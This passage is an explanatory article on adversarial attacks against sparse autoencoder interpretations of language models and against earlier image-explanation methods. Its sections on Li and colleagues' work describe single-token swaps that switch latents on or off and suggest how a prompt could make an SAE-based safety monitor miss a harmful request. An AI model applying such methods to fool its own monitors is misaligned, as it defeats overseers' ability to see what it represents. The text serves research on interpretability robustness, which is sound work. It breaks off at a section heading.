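# Adversarial manipulation of sparse autoencoder features and dictionary-based interpretations

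## Sparse dictionaries, superposition and adversarial inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active entries, called latents, each with a label such as "business news" or "text in French". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use these lists to see what a language or vision model represents on a given input, and some hope to use them to monitor models. An adversary manipulates the list by choosing an input that makes it wrong. A latent switches on when its concept is absent or switches off when its concept is present, while the larger model may behave much as before.

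A harmless case shows the effect. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, took the business headline "Federated sales decline in August" and had a program search for one replacement word that would make its latents resemble those of an unrelated sports headline, "Legendary double for El Guerrouj". The program replaced "sales" with "defenses". Before the swap the two headlines had 27.1% of their most active latents in common, and after it 61.3%. This share is the concept overlap ratio. (The starting figure may look high for unrelated texts, but Li and colleagues add the same short phrase to the end of every input and read the latents there.)

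"Federated defenses decline in August" is an odd headline, but nobody would take it for news about a runner. Part of the shift might be a fair reading, since "defenses" is sometimes used in sport. That explanation fits other swaps less well. When the program replaced "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request about insider trading, the overlap with a question about analog watches rose from 28.7% to 57.9%.

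### From activations to latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector, called the activation, h, for every token position. In current models h has thousands of entries, also called neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that some neurons in vision models match one clear concept, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. Researchers therefore want another description of h, with more entries but fewer active at once, in which each entry might stand for one concept.

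An SAE computes that description in two steps:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. The dot product of that row with h, plus the latent's bias from b_enc, is the latent's pre-activation. The function φ then sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The second line reconstructs the activation by multiplying each active latent by its column of W_dec, summing the results and adding a constant vector. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. The dictionaries that Li and colleagues attacked had between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, far more than h has entries, and the average number active at once (L0) is a tiny fraction of the total.

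Training typically minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z), where S penalizes codes with many nonzero or large entries and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term refers to concepts or rewards a code for staying the same when the input changes slightly.

The common choices of φ are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses k = 64 in its SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model. JumpReLU has a separate positive threshold θ for each latent, which the SAE learns in training. It keeps scores above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Given scores of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, ReLU keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 keep only 0.9.

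*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) argues for a threshold as a way to reduce false positives. A latent's score may be high when its concept is present and low when it is absent, but a low score can still be above zero, so ReLU lets weak false signals through. A more negative bias would remove them, but it would also understate every true signal by the same amount. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, it reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

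If an adversary pushes a false signal above a JumpReLU threshold, the signal passes at full strength. An adversary can also zero a latent that is just above its threshold by slightly lowering its score. Under TopK, an adversary can zero a latent without changing its score at all, by raising k others above it.

Here, a feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent is an entry of z, which estimates a feature. Many papers call latents features too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), keeps the two terms separate because researchers still have to establish whether latents match features. A dictionary may split one feature among several latents, and the encoder, which works in a single pass, may miss the best sparse code that its dictionary allows (the amortization gap).

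### Where the labels come from

The SAE's latents come without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Because a dictionary may hold millions of latents, another language model usually does this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline for generating these explanations.

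The version in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, first generates a description of a latent and then scores it. A program runs the SAE over web text and collects the passages that activate the latent most, plus a sample weighted toward higher activity. A language model (GPT-4o mini) receives these passages with the activating tokens marked and writes the description. For scoring, a language model receives the description and fourteen unmarked passages in shuffled order. Ten are random, two come from the most active passages, and two come from the activity-weighted sample. The model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

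Neuronpedia, the public website from which Li and colleagues took their labels, works in a similar way. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o mini writes its default descriptions, and the site also offers descriptions by the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model may well describe the same passages better. But the SAEBench procedure uses ordinary web text both to write the descriptions and to score them. A high score is therefore evidence that the label predicts the latent on that kind of text, but little evidence that it does so on text someone has picked to mislead.

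### Superposition and interference

The best-developed explanation of why a word unrelated to sport or running can affect the latents of a sports headline starts from the number of things a layer has to represent. Elhage and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction v_i and is present with strength a_i, it contributes a_i v_i to the activation h, which is the sum of these contributions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer uses directions that overlap slightly to represent more features than it has dimensions.

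In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features was worthwhile when they were sparse because they seldom interfered with each other.

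The cost of the packing has an exact form. Suppose one reads off feature j by projecting h onto v_j, with all directions of length one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the strength of feature j, the quantity we want to measure. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with v_j. These overlaps cannot all be zero when there are more features than dimensions.

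Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If one feature is present with strength t, its own readout is t and the other two are −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is perfect. If all three are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. Since the geometry is the same in both cases, whether recovery succeeds depends on the combination of features in the input.

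Real layers have far more room. The Welch bound implies that among 131,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions (the width of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta), at least one pair must have an overlap of at least about 0.015. Suppose the directions are packed so well that every overlap has exactly this size, positive or negative, and that 64 other features are present at strength 1. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the interference is typically about √64 × 0.015, or 0.12. If all the signs agree, the interference is 64 × 0.015, or 0.96, nearly as much as feature j would contribute if it were present at strength 1.

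On ordinary inputs the interference stays near the lower figure, because most features are absent and the contributions of the few that remain have no particular reason to share a sign. A threshold or a negative bias can suppress what is left. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an adversary can overcome this by raising many features that overlap with the target, each by an amount too small to matter alone, and choosing them so that their contributions have the same sign. The total can then exceed the bias. An attacker could also choose contributions of the opposite sign to push a feature that is present below its threshold. Gorton and Lewis note that the mathematics of compressed sensing, which explains why sparse features can be recovered from superposition, guarantees recovery with high probability for random inputs, not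 for chosen ones.

The formula above is a simplification, because an SAE's encoder learns a separate row for each latent, and that row can differ from v_j to reduce the worst overlaps. But before φ is applied, the encoder is a linear map from a few thousand numbers, and no such map can return more independent values than it receives. If the features outnumber the dimensions, some interference reaches φ whatever the rows are, and φ has to filter it with a cutoff that suited the training data.

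### Adversarial inputs and their budgets

The search for adversarial examples began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that a network classified correctly before an attacker altered it but now misclassifies, although a person would still give it its original class. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. The attacker computes which direction of change for each pixel would most increase the network's error, takes a small step that way, pulls any pixel that has moved further than ε back within that limit, and repeats. Stevinson and colleagues, who use vision transformers that classify small photographs, allow 50 steps and five fresh starts.

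The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It keeps the change too small to justify a new answer, so a successful attack reveals something about the network. Without a limit, an attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else. Text has no pixels, so Li and colleagues count tokens and allow only one to change. This budget is cruder because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, which is why the objection about "defenses" deserved an answer. Changes within ε in an image raise no comparable worry.

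In small networks, there is good evidence that interference explains adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective perturbation from the directions in a toy classifier, and it closely matched the perturbations that the step-by-step search found, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as it had classes, the directions became perpendicular and, as Shi and colleagues report, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. For image classifiers of realistic depth, the evidence is correlational. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it causes every adversarial example, and Shi and colleagues consider its importance in deep networks generally unresolved. Gorton and Lewis, however, think it may be the main cause.

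The attacks discussed so far target a model's own answers. An attacker could also target the dictionary and, if features interfere, might be able to make it misrepresent them. The SAE takes the same activation as the model's later layers but applies its own weights and thresholds, and in ordinary use its output is not fed back into the model. A change too small to alter the model's answer might therefore still push dozens of latents across their thresholds, and a person relying on the latents' labels would have no obvious sign of it.

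## What counts as manipulating an interpretation

Latents can change after an edit without anything having gone wrong. If someone replaces "sales" with "football" in a business headline, the latents ought to change. To call an edit a manipulation, one has to compare the latents with something else and show that only one of the two changed. The usual choice is the larger model's behavior, meaning its answer or the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. This gives four cases, since the latents and the behavior can each change or stay the same.

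| | Behavior stays the same | Behavior changes |
|---|---|---|
| Latents stay the same | The edit had no visible effect | Behavior changes alone: anyone watching the latents misses it |
| Latents change | Latents change alone: anyone watching them infers a change that the behavior does not bear out | Both change: the latents may be tracking a real change in the model |

Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers had already drawn up much the same division. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, produced pairs of pictures that look alike and receive the same predicted label but very different explanations. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write this case as

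x → x′ ⇒ g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and f(x) ≈ f(x′)

where f is the model, g is the explanation method and x′ is the altered input. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, call such an attack prediction-preserving. In what they call an explanation-preserving attack, the prediction changes and the explanation stays put.

Both are troubling if latents are used as a monitor. When only the latents change, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a harmful request that the model is about to answer as usual. It also can't detect a change in behavior that leaves the latents unchanged. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) gives medical diagnosis as a setting where this could do serious harm, since doctors would rely on both the classification and its explanation.

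If both the model's output and the interpretation change, the dictionary may be working correctly. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of a picture whose predicted class flips from dog to cat. The explanation can legitimately change, because it now has to explain why the model predicted "cat". An attacker who fools the model has found a fault in the model, and latents that reflect the model's new state are accurate. The interpretation can still be misleading, though. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes attacks that change the class and the explanation together, so that the explanation helps persuade an expert that the wrong class is right.

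If neither the latents nor the model's behavior changes, the interpretation is as accurate as it was before the edit. When an edit reverses the sentence's meaning and still has no effect on either, the model most likely did not encode the difference in h, so the dictionary could not recover it.

The table also applies to SAEs, with one complication. A classifier's explanation is about a prediction, but latents describe an activation, and a model can reach the same answer from quite different activations. "The capital of France is" and "The city with the Eiffel Tower is" both lead to "Paris", and a good dictionary should show different latents for them. Behavior can also change for reasons outside the activation an SAE receives, which comes from one layer at one token position. So even the two troubling cells are only grounds for suspicion. Showing that the dictionary is at fault requires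 holding fixed something more specific than behavior.

### What a claim of robustness has to state

How much this matters depends on whether someone wants the interpretation to be wrong. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes co-operative contexts, where everyone involved wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Debugging is co-operative, but a bank that must explain why it refused a loan is in an adversarial context, because the customer could use a candid explanation to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that many explanations fit the same decision by a complicated model, so the bank can choose one that suits it without anyone noticing.

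Li and colleagues borrow these terms for SAEs but make the adversary a user who writes a prompt that makes the latents look benign or that evades a safety system built on them. The victim is now the developer who runs the SAE. A user can only change the input, whereas a developer who wanted to publish flattering latents could choose the layer, the dictionary and the labels, and would need no adversarial input. Showing that a dictionary withstands hostile prompts therefore does not show that its owner reports it honestly. From here on, "attacker" means someone who controls the input.

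A claim that a dictionary is robust against an attacker should first state what the attacker knows. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) assumes a white-box attacker, who has the full architecture and weights of both the classifier and the method that explains it. Li and colleagues need the same access because their search computes gradients through the language model and the encoder. Anyone has this access when the model is open and the SAE is public. A company's private monitor would be harder to attack, but an attacker might practice on a substitute. Li and colleagues found that swaps chosen on one model also disturb the latents of another, though less.

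The claim should also state which changes the attacker may make. Besides a limit on size, Noppel and Wressnegger list two restrictions that matter for text. The attacker may control only part of the input, as when a user cannot change a developer's hidden instructions, or may need one change that works on many inputs. Li and colleagues let the attacker change any one token or add one at the end. They search each position separately and report the average across positions. A real attacker would use only the best position, so these averages understate what such an attacker could do.

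Then there is the matter of what has to stay fixed, and here four candidates lead to four different conclusions.

- If the meaning of the text stays fixed and the latents change, something between the text and the latents is unstable, but it could be the language model as easily as the SAE.
- If the activation h stays fixed, the fault lies with the SAE. It cannot stay exactly fixed, because the encoder computes the latents from h and nothing else: the same h always gives the same latents. The claim has to name a tolerance, and a sensible one would compare the movement of h with the movement that harmless edits cause.
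- If the verdict of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept) stays fixed, then that one concept is still readable from h. The rest of h may have moved a long way.
- If the output distribution stays fixed, the model will act as before, which is what matters to someone who monitors behavior. As the example of Paris shows, h may still differ for good reasons.

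Li and colleagues enforce none of these during the search, where the only constraint is the limit on edits. Afterwards they check a probe's output on a sample of altered prompts and read some of the model's summaries of its own input. The probe check is useful evidence that a broad topic survives, but it does not establish that h stayed the same.

Finally, the claim has to include a limit on how much the reading may change. Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use "attributional robustness" for different requirements. One group requires the difference between two explanations to be at most a constant K times the difference between the inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Other groups require two nearby inputs with the same predicted class to have explanations within some fixed distance of each other. For nearby inputs, the Lipschitz condition implies the fixed-distance one if the permitted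 distance is large enough, but the reverse isn't true.

A JumpReLU SAE encoder fails a Lipschitz condition by construction. A latent switches on at full strength however small the step that takes its score past the threshold, so no constant K can bound the jump relative to the size of the step. A TopK encoder also fails, because a small step can swap two latents that are nearly tied for the last place, turning one off and the other on at full strength. A plain ReLU encoder satisfies the condition for some K, though K may be too large to be useful.

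### Li and colleagues' definitions

Li and colleagues suppose that a true map f_c takes each text to the concepts it expresses, and that a perfect SAE would match those concepts nearly one to one. A dictionary can then go wrong by giving very different latents to two texts with nearly the same concepts, or nearly the same latents to two texts with very different concepts.

Nobody can compute f_c, so they replace distance in meaning with distance between texts. Their measure d_x is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. With z for the latents of a text and d_z for the distance between two sets of latents, the two kinds of failure become two searches:

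maximize d_z(z₁, z₁′) over x₁′, subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x

minimize d_z(z₁, z₂) over x₂, subject to d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ_x

The maximization looks for a close neighbor of x₁ with latents as different as possible. Li and colleagues call this the untargeted goal, since any difference will do. The minimization looks for a distant text with latents as similar as possible. In practice they fix an unrelated text x₂ in advance and search among the neighbors of x₁ for one that imitates it:

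minimize d_z(z₁′, z₂) over x₁′, subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x

This is the targeted goal, which the paper describes as equivalent to the minimization above because a text one edit away from x₁ is still far from x₂. The claim of equivalence is a little too strong. A successful targeted attack does find two distant texts with similar latents, but the search covers only the neighborhood of x₁, so a failed attack does not rule out such pairs elsewhere.

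The distance d_z comes in two versions. At the population level it concerns the whole list:

d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 − |I_k(z_i) ∩ I_k(z_j)| / k

Here I_k(z) is the set of the k most active latents, and the fraction is the concept overlap ratio. Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents active on x₂. For the headlines about sales and the runner, the swap lowered d_z from 0.729 to 0.387. At the individual level, the attacker targets a single latent t, and d_z is 1 if t is active on only one of the two texts and 0 otherwise.

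These formulas compare latents with text and do not measure the model's behavior, so a high score alone does not place an attack in any cell of the table. A successful untargeted attack belongs under "latents change alone" only if a further check shows that the model's behavior did not change.

### Whether edit distance tracks meaning

The step from meaning to edits rests on an explicit assumption, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂ and all pairs of texts,

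L₁ · d_x(x_i, x_j) ≤ d_c(f_c(x_i), f_c(x_j)) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x_i, x_j)

where d_c is distance in meaning. In words, each edit changes the meaning by at least a little and at most a moderate amount. Li and colleagues justify this by observing that small edits typically shift meaning only slightly and gradually.

"The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are one edit apart, so the right-hand inequality holds only if L₂ is large enough to cover a reversal of meaning. If no two meanings differ by more than M, then L₂ = M satisfies the inequality for every pair of texts, because different texts are at least one edit apart. But the inequality then gives no protection against small edits, since it allows a single edit to change the meaning as much as any change can.

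Synonyms limit the lower constant, L₁. "The shop is big" and "The shop is large" are one edit apart, like the two sentences about the bridge, but they mean the same thing or very nearly so. If any two synonyms are exact, L₁ has to be zero and the assumption is false. If synonyms are only nearly exact, L₁ is tiny. Paraphrases lower it further. "The committee rejected the plan" and "Members voted the proposal down" are five edits apart if each word is a token, so L₁ can be at most a fifth of the slight difference in their meaning. Over all texts, the assumption is therefore either false or too loose to be useful.

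This problem affects some experiments more than others. The untargeted goal depends on the right-hand inequality because it counts any large change in the latents as a failure, even if the new token justifies that change. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the search turns "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views". The edit removes a company's name and inserts the name of a programming component, so some retail latents should deactivate and some code latents should activate. A probe that only detects whether a headline concerns business would miss the difference.

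The targeted goal is easier to justify. Li and colleagues choose x₂ from a different category, such as sports when x₁ is business, and for most models keep only pairs whose latents initially overlap by less than 30%. They need to assume only that no single token turns a business headline into a report about a runner, which is easy to accept. They do not rely on edit distance to show that the two texts are unrelated.

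To avoid this problem, they also asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each input with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed among the most active, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the individual latents they were tracking switched on or off. So roughly a third of the most active latents can change when the meaning barely changes and nobody is attacking. This is the right baseline for an untargeted attack. An overlap of 60% after an adversarial swap would be unremarkable if synonym swaps alone already reduced it from 100% to 66%.

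### Which measure of change to use

The overlap ratio counts latents and ignores their strengths. Take an input with five active latents of strengths 10, 8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and let an edit replace the last three with three others of equal strength. Two of the five latents survive, so the overlap is 40%. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two codes as vectors, gives

(10² + 8²) / (10² + 8² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 164 / 164.14 ≈ 0.999

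The interpretation is mostly lost by one measure but almost unchanged by the other. Other changes to the same five latents make the two measures differ in other ways.

| Change to the code | Concept overlap | Cosine similarity | Latents that switch on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the three weakest with others of equal strength | 40% | 0.999 | 6 |
| Exchange the strengths of the strongest and the weakest | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
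| Switch off the latent of strength 0.3 | 80% | 0.9997 | 1 |

Overlap suits a person who reads an unweighted list of labels, since that person would see three new labels out of five. If the display also shows strengths, overlap exaggerates the first change and misses the second entirely. Cosine similarity is the better choice when another program takes in the whole code, for example to find texts with similar latents. (Li and colleagues' search itself follows cosine similarity, computed on the scores before the cutoff, because the overlap ratio has no useful gradient. They then judge the results by overlap.)

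The individual-level measure, not the cosine or the overlap, is the right one for a monitor that sounds an alarm when one particular latent fires. If that latent is the one with strength 0.3, the third change disables the monitor but barely changes the cosine. In a code with 64 active latents, losing that latent would leave the overlap at 98.4%.

It makes sense to compare the reconstructions ĥ when testing whether the SAE represents the activation differently. A dictionary may contain several near-duplicates of one direction, and an edit that swaps one duplicate for another lowers the overlap but barely changes ĥ. In the first change above, ĥ moves by about 4% of its own length if the dictionary directions involved are perpendicular unit vectors.

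A fall in overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether strong latents changed or only the weakest ones on the list. Li and colleagues report a case in which only two of the five strongest latents keep their place after a swap, which is more worrying than the same percentage among weak latents. Such figures would be useful for every attack. Choosing a metric that suits its use is also a problem outside SAE research. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* that purity metrics from disentanglement learning, a field that tries to separate independent factors in data, are not appropriate for models that learn human concepts.

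### Whether benchmarks test for manipulation

None of the eight metrics in *SAEBench* measures how latents change when someone alters the input to manipulate them. Several of its tests intervene on the latents instead. RAVEL, for instance, copies latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Targeted Probe Perturbation sets latents to zero and measures the drop in probe accuracy. The list of tests on the software package's PyPI page, *SAE Bench*, adds another version of a probing test but no test of altered inputs.

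The absorption metric in *SAEBench* comes closest to measuring manipulation. Absorption happens when a specific latent takes over from a general one, so that a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the words that start with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. This suppression happens without an adversary, but an attacker who knew the 5% could use those words to evade the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for such misses more generally by checking whether a latent fires on new texts similar to those that activate it. Both tests estimate how often a latent fails on ordinary text, and a latent may rarely fail there even when an attacker can make it fail at will.

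Later work on benchmarks has mostly gone in another direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends comparing each new design with SAEs in which part of the network is frozen during training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the reliability of the scores from six *SAEBench* evaluations. He ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. At one common setting, the standard deviation of the Targeted Probe Perturbation score was 23% of its mean. At another setting, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

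A robustness score would need the same scrutiny. Noppel and Wressnegger define robustness over every permitted input, but a search tries only some of them. Li and colleagues used one graphics processor and expect more computing power to produce stronger attacks. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak search. Two dictionaries' scores are comparable only if both dictionaries were tested with the same search and the same amount of computation.

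Synthetic data would remove the other main obstacle, which is that we don't know which concepts each text contains. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from a known list of features, so they know which features are present in each activation and can check whether the right latents fire. An attacker could then search for a small change to an activation that leaves the same features present, and any latent that switched on or off would clearly be an error. However, the benchmark draws its activations at random, so it seldom tests the worst case.

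## Earlier cases: saliency maps, concept vectors and feature visualizations

Attacks on SAEs have predecessors in computer vision. From 2017 on, researchers found ways to mislead people who interpret image classifiers with saliency maps, concept vectors or feature visualizations. Some attacks alter the picture being explained. Others alter the classifier's weights or the example pictures that define a concept. Anyone can submit an altered picture, but usually only a developer can retrain a classifier.

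### Changing the picture

A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to a classifier's prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels, so a pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would change the class's score a lot. Integrated gradients refines this by summing the gradients over a series of images that runs from a neutral reference image to the original.

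Ghorbani and colleagues attacked both, and a third method called DeepLIFT, on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. Their search works like the one for ordinary adversarial examples, except that each step increases the difference between the new map and the original instead of the classifier's error. After 300 steps, the program returns the image whose map changed most, chosen from those that kept their original label. The attacker can also choose where to move the importance. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved it to a cloud above the truck, and the classifier still labeled the image "trailer truck".

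As a baseline, they shifted each pixel up or down by ε at random. With ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps' overall shape hardly changed, however, so this measure can exaggerate the effect of noise. How far the map's center of mass moved was a better guide to what a person would notice. The concept overlap ratio can exaggerate changes in the same way. The search reduced both overlap and rank correlation far more than noise did, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

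Explanations that don't involve pixels were vulnerable too. Influence functions explain a classifier's answer by identifying the training pictures that affected it most. A single-step attack on a classifier that separates roses from sunflowers pushed an average of three of the five most influential pictures out of the top five. In one case, the classifier became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential training pictures changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

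Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker control of the whole map. With g for the classifier's output, m for the map and m* for the map the attacker wants, they searched for an altered picture x′ that minimizes

‖m(x′) − m*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map toward the target, the second keeps the output from changing, and γ sets the balance between them. The search covered 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods. No picture changed class, and the typical change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. One picture of a dog ended up with the map of a cat, and another picture's map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

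### The curvature argument

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why such small changes are enough. Here g(x) is now only the score of the predicted class, and the saliency map is its gradient.

1. All pictures with the same score as x form a surface in pixel space. An attacker who wants to keep the score must stay on this surface, but it has only one dimension fewer than the space, so there are many thousands of directions to move in.
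2. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface at every point. Its length does not affect the relative importance of the pixels, so the map amounts to the direction in which the surface faces, n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.
3. If the surface were flat, n would be the same everywhere and no move along it could change the map. When a short move changes the map a great deal, the surface must therefore bend sharply. Its principal curvatures measure how fast n turns per unit of distance. Call the largest of them, in absolute value, λ_max.
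4. A path of length d along the surface can change n by at most |λ_max| · d.
5. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The curvature at an edge is infinite, so step 4 sets no limit there.

A two-pixel classifier shows the effect of an edge. Let g(x₁, x₂) be the larger of the two values, which a ReLU network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The images (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both score 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, so all the importance moves from the first pixel to the second.

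The proposed remedy is to round off the edges. Softplus, defined as (1/β) log(1 + e^{βt}), is a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. For a network with softplus in place of ReLU, and a gradient that does not come too close to zero, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

where p and q are nearby pictures with the same score, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit. In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the maps become (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), which are nearly identical.

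The user applies this β-smoothing only when computing the explanation, leaving the classifier unchanged. In the experiments, it recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but these attacks ended much further from the target map than attacks on unsmoothed maps. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave about the same protection but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation.

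The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular map, because C may be large and the path along a bent surface may be much longer than the straight line between two similar pictures. A user may prefer the steadier map that smoothing produces, but it describes a blurred version of the network. At (1, 0.99), for example, the real network ignores small changes to the second pixel, while the smoothed map gives that pixel half the importance.

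Ghorbani and colleagues used second derivatives to reach a related explanation. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every picture, so the map cannot change. In a nonlinear model, many tiny changes that all push in the same direction can turn the gradient, and their combined effect grows with the number of pixels. Interference in superposition adds up in the same way when the signs agree. They also point out that a gradient map remains correct after the attack, because it accurately gives the network's sensitivity at the altered picture. The user is wrong to assume that a map for one picture also holds for very similar pictures. Whether the same defense applies to altered latents depends on whether the activation changed as well.

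### Changing the examples that define a concept

Saliency maps explain answers in terms of pixels, but users often want to know about concepts, such as whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) answers such questions. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the classifier and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The vector v perpendicular to the probe's boundary points toward "more striped". For each zebra picture, the method then computes

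∇s(h) · v

where h is the activation at that layer and s(h) is the zebra score that the later layers compute from it. A positive value means that moving h toward "striped" would raise the zebra score.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, includes a small test with two sets of adversarial images that a classifier labeled as zebras. Their stripe scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras, which suggested that TCAV might help detect such images. But the attacks targeted only the classifier's output, not the stripe scores.

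Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the striped examples and left the zebra images unchanged. They averaged the activations of 1,000 unrelated pictures, then changed each striped picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to move its activation as close as possible to that average. The pictures still look striped to a person, but a probe trained on them no longer finds the direction for stripes. In four layers of the classifier InceptionV1, the stripe score for zebras was between 0.66 and 0.90 with clean examples and between 0.17 and 0.44 with altered ones, whichever layer the attack had targeted.

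An attacker can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that their activations resembled those of a honeycomb texture, and TCAV then rated "corgi" as important for recognizing honeycombs. The attacks also worked on other classifiers. Striped pictures altered to attack InceptionV1 lowered the stripe score in a MobileNetV2 and, at all but one of the blocks tested, in a vision transformer.

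Brown and Kvinge argue that the method is brittle even without an attacker, because random noise on the striped pictures also lowered the scores. Their figures support this mainly for one layer, where noise reduced the score from 0.90 to 0.62. In the other three layers, noise lowered the score by at most 0.08, so most of the effect there came from the search.

The attacker needs write access to the example pictures, which users don't normally have. But researchers share and reuse sets of example pictures, so one corrupted set can distort the analysis of every later input, while an altered zebra picture distorts only the analysis of that picture. A visual check may not reveal the corruption, since the pictures Brown and Kvinge generated from the corrupted vectors had odd colors but still resembled the original concept.

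TCAV is vulnerable partly because it depends so much on the choice of examples. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) had already reported that results vary significantly with the random seed, which determines the random pictures used as the contrast. It proposed learning the vector from adversarial perturbations and found that this also weakened later attacks at intermediate layers, which is a different problem from corrupted examples. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presented another attack on TCAV and showed that two newer ways of computing the vectors, PatternCAV and FastCAV, amount to classifiers with a separating boundary, even though neither starts from an ordinary linear classifier. If so, corrupted examples may well mislead them too.

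### Changing the model

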